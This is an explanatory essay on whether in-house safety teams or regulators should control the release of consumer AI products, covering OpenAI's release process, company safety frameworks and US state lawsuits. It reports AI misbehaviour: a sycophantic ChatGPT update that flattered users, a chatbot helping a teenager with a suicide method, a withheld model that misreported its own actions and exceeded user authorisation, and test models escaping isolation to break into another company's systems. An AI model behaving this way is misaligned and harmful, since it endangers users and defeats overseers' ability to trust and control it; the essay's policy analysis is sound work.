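# In-house safety teams and outside regulators: who should make consumer AI products safe?

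## How consumer AI products are released and who can stop them

A consumer AI product is an AI service or device that a company offers to the general public. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the best known. Others include image generators, talking toys and companion apps, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies train the underlying AI model and also build the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others use another firm's model. Replika, an app for creating AI friends, once ran on OpenAI's technology. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and had 800 million weekly users three years later, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

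In-house safety teams and regulators are both responsible for keeping consumer AI products from harming their users. An in-house safety team is a group of employees or a company committee that looks for harm a product may do and tries to reduce it. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety duties. In the United States, regulators include state attorneys general, who can sue.

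### Five kinds of harm

The harms to ordinary users, and to the people around them, fall mostly into five kinds:

- Encouragement of self-harm. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and its last messages before his death in April gave practical help with the method.
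- Emotional dependence. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings.
- Sexual content reaching minors. In Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), a press release, the online-safety educators complained that adult ChatGPT accounts stayed adult accounts even after the user claimed to be 13. Whatever adults may see is then open to a child.
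- Sexual images of real people. Someone gives an image generator a photograph of a classmate and asks for a nude version, the sort of use that brought regulators down on xAI's chatbot Grok. World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* lists the "industrial creation" of such images among the most pressing AI risks. The victim need never have touched the product.
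- Dangerous advice. ChatGPT reportedly endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication, an incident that appears in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the company.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries described nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Such cases are rare relative to total use. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened attachment to the chatbot. That 0.07% is about 560,000 people, though the estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse. The harm is also hard to test for because it is rare, and a random sample of 100 users would probably include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania.

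### From training to rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it had made the chatbot flatter users. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains fairly candidly how the company prepares a release and what went wrong with this one. Other companies may follow a different order, but the episode gives a good idea of who has a say at each stage.

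Engineers first train the model by fine-tuning a base model on examples of ideal answers and then running reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A signal can represent correctness, safety, or whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's personality. For the April update, the engineers added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The people who choose the training methods and reward signals make the decisions at this stage, and their colleagues can object, but outsiders have no part in it.

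Internal tests then narrow the many candidate versions to a handful. Some tests are only for information, while others, which OpenAI calls blocking evaluations, can stop a launch. In spring 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, whereas its rival Anthropic had built one in 2022. An employee worried about a problem the blocking tests don't cover can only argue against the launch, which is a weaker position than having a failed test to point to. Whoever chooses the blocking tests therefore makes much of the launch decision in advance.

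The list has grown since. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, emotional reliance and sexual content. It also reports results for conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The new model scored better than its predecessor in all six under-18 areas. OpenAI warns that the test cases are deliberately hard, so the scores do not show how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

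People also try each model by hand. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" on the leading candidate, known internally as HH. The team reported that it felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and gave too much praise, and staff opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI also uses red teamers, who attack a product to find its weak points, for its most advanced models and for risky new features. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* describes OpenAI's standing network of red teamers outside the company. All these testers can object, but someone else decides how to respond.

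In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their thumbs-up rates, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use with those of other users. Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Users' reactions can influence a release, but they are a poor check on flattery, since a person who enjoys it will give it a thumbs-up. A big launch may also go out in stages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

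Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Its metrics were good, but a few experts were uneasy about it, and OpenAI launched it. The company later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. The promise is substantial, but OpenAI named no person or committee with the power to block a launch.

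The rollout of HH began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours. Anyone can object after a launch, but the company decides what to do unless a court or regulator orders it to act, and it can respond only to problems it looks for. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but had not begun to search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback did not end the flattery, because OpenAI returned to a late March version that was also sycophantic in order to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

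A company can also stop a release before the product reaches the public. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due in ChatGPT the following month. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the model gave up less easily on difficult tasks but was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised.

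### Why a chatbot is unlike a toaster or a drug

One careful inspection of a chatbot is much less likely to stay useful for years than an inspection of a toaster or a drug. A toaster is finished when it leaves the factory, and an engineer who tests one learns a good deal about all the others. A drug also keeps its formula after approval.

Consumer AI products keep changing after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024, and the pace has since increased. It published GPT-6 Astra's safety report on 3 September 2026, added information on two related models on 22 September, and a week later added information on "dots", a line of always-on agents. MacRumors (2026) reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Sol made for chat was reaching paying customers on 23 November. System prompts can change in any week.

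Consumer AI products behave differently with each user. An answer depends on the conversation so far, what the product has saved from earlier ones, the personality the user has picked, and whether the company thinks the user is a minor. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its guardrails could "degrade" in long conversations, a failure that short tests would miss. In 2026, testers for Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, tried ChatGPT for Teens on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. They talked about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. Safe on Social noted that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive history. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the parental controls were fully active. Outsiders cannot easily settle such disputes because only the user and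 the company can see a chat, as Belli pointed out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026).

The company can also change or withdraw the product remotely. OpenAI changed ChatGPT for hundreds of millions of people in one night, whereas a toaster recall depends on owners who may never hear of it. The same power lets a company change a product after it has passed a test. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, nobody can recall the copies.

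Some people think a company's duty to release safe products matters more than the differences between AI and other products. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. That seems right about the duty, but it is much easier to find out whether brakes work than whether an AI product is safe.

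### Advice, authority and timing

Release authority is the recognised power to delay, change or halt a launch. The right to advise against a launch is much weaker, and a team's title may not show which of the two it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, explicitly separates them. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to launch and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board can reverse the decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

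The framework applies only to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single teenager's death and a chatbot that flatters people both fall far below that threshold. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a frontier model could move from one stage to the next.

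Outside testers can also only advise. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media rated the product an unacceptable risk, with failures in five areas. The rating did not oblige OpenAI to do anything. A model maker has more leverage over a company whose product depends on its model. OpenAI stopped working with Replika after some OpenAI staff raised concerns about the app, and in 2021 it barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

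A safety standard is a requirement that a product or a company's process must meet. Enforcement is how a regulator secures compliance, using demands for information, investigations, orders, fines, lawsuits or bans. A standard can exist with very little enforcement. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company still released a sycophantic update. Belli sees a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which rely primarily on companies assessing themselves. The company runs the tests, chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour, and no third party has to confirm the results.

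Required tests and approvals apply before a product's release, while liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, applies afterwards, usually through a lawsuit. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued it in their own courts. Their allegations, so far unproven, ranged from dangerous medical advice to coaching young users towards self-harm. Damages cannot undo a death, but the prospect of paying them may change what a company does before its next launch, so liability may also prevent some harm.

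### The question and three answers

There are three positions on who should have the power and duty to decide whether a consumer AI product is safe enough to release, and to pull it if it proves unsafe. The first is that in-house safety teams should do this, with authority to stop a release. The investor David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency czar, takes a broader version of this view, saying that AI companies themselves should manage any safety risks, according to CBS News. The second is that regulators should set standards and enforce them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which opens with the claims against the companion-chatbot company Character.AI, calls for legal duties in place of voluntary commitments. The third is supervised self-regulation, in which the law requires each company to run its own safety controls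 and a public body checks them.

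## The case for in-house safety teams that can stop a release

"First and foremost, it is on them to make their products safe," David Sacks said of the AI companies in September 2026, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He added that companies that cannot do so should step aside for people who can. Sacks co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. He is also a venture capitalist who has invested in SpaceX and Facebook, so he has a stake in how governments treat technology companies.

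Sacks thinks companies already have good reasons to be careful. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints a post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He argued that a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack faces huge product-liability claims, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. He objected to any government approval process that would supersede product liability. He was writing about the most powerful models, but his reasoning also applies to companion apps. His point about customers is weaker there, because people will probably drop a chatbot that ignores their instructions but may well stay with one that flatters them. OpenAI's users preferred the sycophantic April 2025 update when they tried it.

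According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), Sacks said in a Bloomberg interview that he would accept limited transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

Others in the industry share his general outlook. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reported that founders and investors were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach in October 2026. The leaders of the largest AI companies have more mixed views. In The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said that alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, could be "the gating factor for scaling". On that view, safety work could set the pace of development. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic argues that its own safety staff are enough. In *Democratic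 governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asked governments to enact safety and security requirements. According to CBS News, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluation of models, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea.

### What insiders can do

Employees try a product before the public does. Before OpenAI launched its April 2025 update, its Model Behavior team noticed that the update felt wrong. If the team had had the authority to stop the release, it could have kept the update from the public.

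Employees also know how the product works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, when OpenAI invited four outside organisations to assess its models in November 2026, it offered them saved versions of the models, source code, training data and conversations with its engineers. OpenAI's own researchers work with these every day. Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and that an audit usually captures a single moment. The last problem is serious for a product that can change in any week.

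An in-house team can act within hours. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt the same day it decided to withdraw the April update. A regulator would first have had to hear about the flattery, gather evidence and find a legal power that covered it.

An in-house team can also fix the cause of a problem. If a chatbot flatters people, the company's engineers can remove the reward signal that encouraged the flattery, whereas a regulator can fine the company. In 2025, OpenAI described how its platform safety teams write usage policies, monitor models in use, act against abuse and pass what they learn to the teams that make the models safer.

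Finally, an in-house team can deal with harms that regulators did not foresee. Anthropic's early test for sycophancy is an example, though OpenAI was equally free to create one and had no such test when it needed it. The benefit of this discretion therefore depends on how good the team is. Companies also promise little about looking for unforeseen harms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk. Nine scored zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none scored above 10%.

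### Who decides at each company

The policies on catastrophic risk are also the best public record of how companies build release authority.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's Safety Advisory Group as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the group reviews every frontier model the company plans to release. It also reviews much more capable agents, and changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights, that make an earlier assessment out of date. If it is unclear whether a model needs review, the group decides.

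The review has two stages. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for a deeper study by human experts. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report that sets out the ways severe harm could occur, what would prevent it and how well those measures work. The group can then ask for more tests, or recommend release, stronger safeguards or a different kind of launch. It must try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive still makes the final decision, subject to the board, but the group has a lot of influence over the evidence.

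Anthropic gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a share in the decision. Stelling and colleagues describe how this worked under version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic tested models at fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power. The chief executive and the officer received reports on capabilities and safeguards, and together made the "ultimate determination". The wording doesn't specify what would happen if they disagreed.

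Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board of directors. Under the same policy, the company consulted the Trust about policy changes and sent it each deployment decision, with the Safeguards Report and any feedback, before going ahead. The Trust could therefore object before the company acted, but the chief executive and the officer still made the decision.

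Google DeepMind's policy has become less informative about who reviews its models. The reviews depend on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model poses a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 named three review bodies: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". A reader of the current policy can't tell who sits on the body or who can overrule it.

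Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. A joint board adds a second company that has its own reputation to protect but also wants to sell the product. Under Microsoft's own framework, designated senior executives have authority over risk.

Of the twelve policies, the one from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, describes its committee most clearly. The company's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel, so outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible.

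### What gives a team real authority

A safety team's power depends partly on whom it reports to. If it reports to the executive in charge of a launch, its members rely on that executive for pay and promotion, and objecting to the launch puts both at risk. Reporting directly to the board reduces that dependence.

A team also needs its own access to data. Schuett notes that risk managers may not realise they see only what product staff choose to show them. For a chatbot, the team would need failed tests, A/B results and a way to study real conversations, including long ones, where safeguards weaken.

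A safety team's resources matter because its work competes with the product for computing power. In summer 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI then introduced adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A team that has to ask for such resources each time can fail even if no one overrules it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer the task of ensuring that the policy had enough resources.

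Protection from dismissal is harder to find, and the one-year terms on OpenAI's advisory group offer little of it. A company can also reorganise a team out of existence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation if they report breaches. That helps people who speak up, but someone who blocks a profitable launch also needs job security.

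A safety team's power to stop a release may depend most on what happens by default when it objects. Suppose a safety team objects on Thursday to a launch planned for Friday, and the chief executive is travelling. At one company the launch goes ahead unless the chief executive cancels it, while at another it waits until the safety team approves it. Even if the two teams have the same staff and budget, only the second can stop the release on its own.

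OpenAI has moved towards the second arrangement for training its most powerful models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until the work met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. An equivalent rule for consumer products might keep a new chatbot personality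 away from teenagers until the safety team had approved the results of long test conversations.

### Three lines of defence

Companies in finance and other industries often divide responsibility for risk through a model called the three lines of defence. Schuett proposed that AI companies adopt it. Take a company that wants its companion chatbot to remember what users confided months ago:

- The product managers and engineers are the first line. They build the memory feature and own its risks, so they must find out whether it makes lonely users more dependent and change it if it does.
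- The risk managers and compliance lawyers are the second line. They supply expertise and challenge the product staff, for instance by pointing out that a ten-minute test reveals little about a friendship that lasts all year.
- The internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results, and they report to the board.

The power to stop a release complicates this division. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to. Schuett puts compliance lawyers in the first line if they have decision power and in the second if they only give support. By the same logic, a safety team with a veto shares ownership of the risk and cannot independently check its own decisions, so its company needs internal auditors even more.

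In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% said their organisation followed the model, though the survey left out people who did not know it. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the AI research labs had adopted it. Critics object that product staff have incentives to put profit before safety, that risk managers are too close to those staff and often lack the expertise to challenge them, and that putting several people in charge leaves no one responsible.

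There is little evidence that the model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole model reduces risk, only research on internal audit. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk, not actual risk. The model looks like a sensible way to find responsibilities nobody has taken on, but nobody has shown that it would make chatbots safer.

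### What twelve companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores.

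Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median was 20%. So companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another.

These are the scores of eight companies for three kinds of oversight:

| Company | Board risk committee | Internal audit | Outside audit |
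|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 25% | 90% |
| Cohere | 10% or less | 0% | 25% |

Naver, a South Korean company, and OpenAI both scored 90% for their board committees. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Some of the better scores reflect limited checks, such as Anthropic's outside reviews, which covered whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Ten companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide on a launch, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions.

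The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual published summary of tests, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. The researchers also checked only whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was good. SaferAI had helped G42 write its policy, which came third, although the researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score. The study is good evidence that companies have promised little independent oversight, but much weaker evidence about how safe their products are.

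Some of the policies have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with a third version, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and explained why at length. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August.

The biggest change may be in outside scrutiny. All twelve companies had scored zero for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo planned to send six people for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the programme but complained that it fell short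 of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about how ChatGPT treats a lonely teenager.

### Which structures cover everyday harm

Most of these structures would not require anyone to review an ordinary consumer harm. OpenAI's framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that AI makes possible a severe harm people could not already cause with existing tools, and that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence grows slowly and a company can often remedy it, so it would probably not qualify even without the threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In 2025 OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, and it studies its models' effects on emotional well-being separately.

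Other companies' policies come a little closer. Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation, and Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. But both policies concern harm on a very large scale, so a chatbot that persuades one person to stop taking medication would not trigger either.

OpenAI handles everyday harms mainly through its platform safety teams, its launch tests for matters such as self-harm, and the Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including care and harm minimisation, and acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect those values. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major model release over safety concerns of any size, but a change to ChatGPT's personality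 may not count as a major release. OpenAI sometimes holds back a model for faults well short of catastrophe, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has not published a rule that gives a named person or team the power to stop a launch over self-harm or emotional dependence.

Companies could fill this gap with the risk teams they already have. Schuett advised big technology companies to widen the duties of these teams, which mostly handle business risks such as litigation, instead of creating separate teams for AI. Wrongful death suits have already made self-harm and emotional dependence a litigation risk. A company could add these harms to the risk team's duties, give the team access to the relevant tests and conversations, and require its approval for any launch that affects them.

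## The case for regulators that set and enforce safety standards

A company that gives its safety team a veto can also take the veto away, or close the team. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the two Meta teams he had worked on, Civic Integrity and Responsible AI, no longer existed. He called voluntary self-regulation "a myth" and asked for binding rules. People who share his view argue that a company should not be the judge of whether its own products are safe to launch, that competition puts careful firms at a disadvantage, and that only public rules bind every seller and are accountable to voters.

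### The referee and the players

In June 2026, Connor Leahy, the US executive director of the campaign group ControlAI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that regulation should never come from industry: "In every sport, you have to separate the referee from the team players." He would give government the authority despite doubts about its current capabilities. Leahy was talking about the most powerful models, but the comparison fits ChatGPT at least as well. In April 2025, OpenAI wanted to release a new version of ChatGPT and also decided how much weight to give the testers who thought it felt off.

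State attorneys general object to companies judging their own fixes. xAI announced changes to Grok after the chatbot produced sexual images of women and children. In January 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James and 34 other attorneys general replied that the changes were not enough, according to her office's *Attorney General James Demands More Action from xAI*. They asked how xAI would make sure that Grok could no longer produce such images, and wanted an assurance that the new safeguards did not simply put the feature behind a paywall.

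The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make the more serious accusation that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. The incidents in the complaints may all have happened before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

A conflict of interest does not prove that a company decided badly. OpenAI, for example, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Leahy's argument is strongest in close cases, where the evidence is mixed and the launch is worth a lot of money.

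### The incentive argument as a formula

The argument about incentives fits in two lines. Let p be the chance that a launch causes serious harm, H the size of the harm in money, s the share of that harm the company expects to bear, and D the cost of delay. The company delays when

s × p × H > D

Society bears all of the harm, so it wants the company to delay when

p × H > D

A new feature in a hypothetical companion app has a 2% chance of causing $500 million in harm, and delaying it would cost $4 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so waiting is better for society. If the company expects to bear 20% of the harm, its expected loss is only $2 million and it launches. If it expects to bear 50%, its expected loss is $5 million and it waits. The threshold is 40%, where the company's expected loss equals the cost of delay.

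This can happen even if nobody at the company is reckless. A company often pays for only part of the harm because some families never sue, others cannot prove that the chatbot caused it, and a small firm can run out of money. A company worth $20 million can pay for at most 4% of a $500 million harm, however good the courts are.

Enforcement raises the share of a harm's cost that a company expects to bear. Suppose a product could cause $500 million of harm, and the company expects that harm, if it happens, to cost it $100 million in damages and lost business, or 20% of the total. If a regulator has a 50% chance of proving a breach and would fine the company $300 million, the expected fine is $150 million. This raises the company's expected cost to $250 million, or 50% of the harm. If the regulator had only a 10% chance of proving the breach, the fine would have to be $1.5 billion to have the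 same effect. A regulator that is good at proving breaches can therefore use much smaller fines.

A fine for skipping a required test can be smaller still, because the company risks it whether or not anyone gets hurt. In the example, the company's expected loss is $2 million less than the cost of delay. Suppose the law requires a safety test that would cause this delay. If a company that skips the test has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a fine a little above $20 million is enough to deter it. A fine imposed only if the harm happened would have to exceed $1 billion. This is probably the best reason to have safety standards as well as lawsuits.

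Enforcement can also push s, the share of the harm a company expects to pay for, too high. Suppose another feature has a 2% chance of causing $150 million of harm. The expected harm is $3 million, less than the $4 million cost of delay, so launching is better for society. But a company that expects fines and damages worth 150% of the harm expects to lose $4.5 million, so it holds the feature back.

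David Sacks thinks liability and customers already make companies careful, which implies that s is high today. The attorneys general think it is low. When New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect, James said that no company should be able to profit from a companion that puts its users at risk (New York Governor's Office, *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*). There seems to be no good estimate of s for any chatbot, and it probably differs a lot between a company like OpenAI and a two-person start-up. The formula also assumes that the company knows p. A company that thinks its product is safe will launch it even if it expects to pay for all the harm the product causes.

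### What rivals do to the cost of delay

Competition raises D, the company's cost of delay. Suppose $2.5 million of the hypothetical company's $4 million is business it would lose to a rival that launched first. Society mostly doesn't lose that money, since the rival gains it. If a rule makes the rival wait too, the company's cost of delay falls to $1.5 million. The company then waits even if it expects to bear only 20% of the harm, because its expected loss of $2 million exceeds that cost. A rule that applies to both companies can therefore change the decision even if no one is fined.

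Harris gave the senators an example from his time at Facebook. In 2018 the company cut back on viral videos in favour of posts from friends and family. TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook and Instagram later promoted their own short videos to win users back. TikTok surely had other reasons for growing, so it is hard to say how much the change hurt Facebook.

Google's response to ChatGPT is better evidence. According to a New York Times article that Harris attached to his testimony, Google's chief executive had decided within nine days of ChatGPT's release to ready a slate of AI products immediately. Google's top lawyer told a council of executives that approvals would go through a "green lane". One slide included the question of what the company was missing to speed them up. Google kept some of its caution. Jen Gennai, its director of responsible innovation, said the company agreed to limit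 the rollout and call the chatbot an experiment. But the technology was no safer than it had been nine days earlier, and Google moved faster because waiting now put it at a greater competitive disadvantage.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that companies have very strong commercial reasons to launch fast. She thinks government approval before a release would face the same pressure and could easily be rushed, and she does not want to give either industry or government full control.

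Customers who dislike a flattering chatbot can switch to another, but people harmed by someone else's use of a product can't protect themselves by switching. If a girl's classmate tries to make a nude image of her and one image generator refuses, the classmate can try another. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

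### Rules for every seller

Some of the companies make this argument themselves. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every US state over teenagers' social media addiction for $18 billion and agreed to stronger child-safety measures. According to KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), those measures did not bind other companies, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. When the eight states sued OpenAI two months later, its spokesperson asked for policies that apply to the whole industry. Such policies would suit OpenAI as a defendant, but the time lost to delay also supports them.

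China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are an example of one rule moving several sellers together. Early that month, according to ABC Color's *China endurece la regulación de servicios de IA que imitan personalidad* (2026), ByteDance and Alibaba both announced that they would close the custom agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Neither had to fear losing users to the other. The closures may also show what happens when s goes too high. The two companies may have closed some harmless agents along with the risky ones, since the agents differed in tasks and skills as well as conversational style, and the rules exempt work assistants and educational tools that do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

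A public rule binds every seller only if a regulator can reach them all. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images, began to apply on 2 December 2026. That day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires. One day is too short to judge a ban. Philipp Hacker, a law professor who welcomed it, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that it should at least make large companies think harder about safeguards. The worst sellers may be anonymous sites outside the EU, which have less to lose than large companies do.

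### Answering to voters

A parent who thinks ChatGPT is too lax with teenagers cannot vote out the head of ChatGPT, but in most US states they can vote out the attorney general. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, and some campaigned on AI safety, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI come from both major parties. One of them, Kris Kobach of Kansas, said in The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* that the states would not "hold our breath" for federal legislation.

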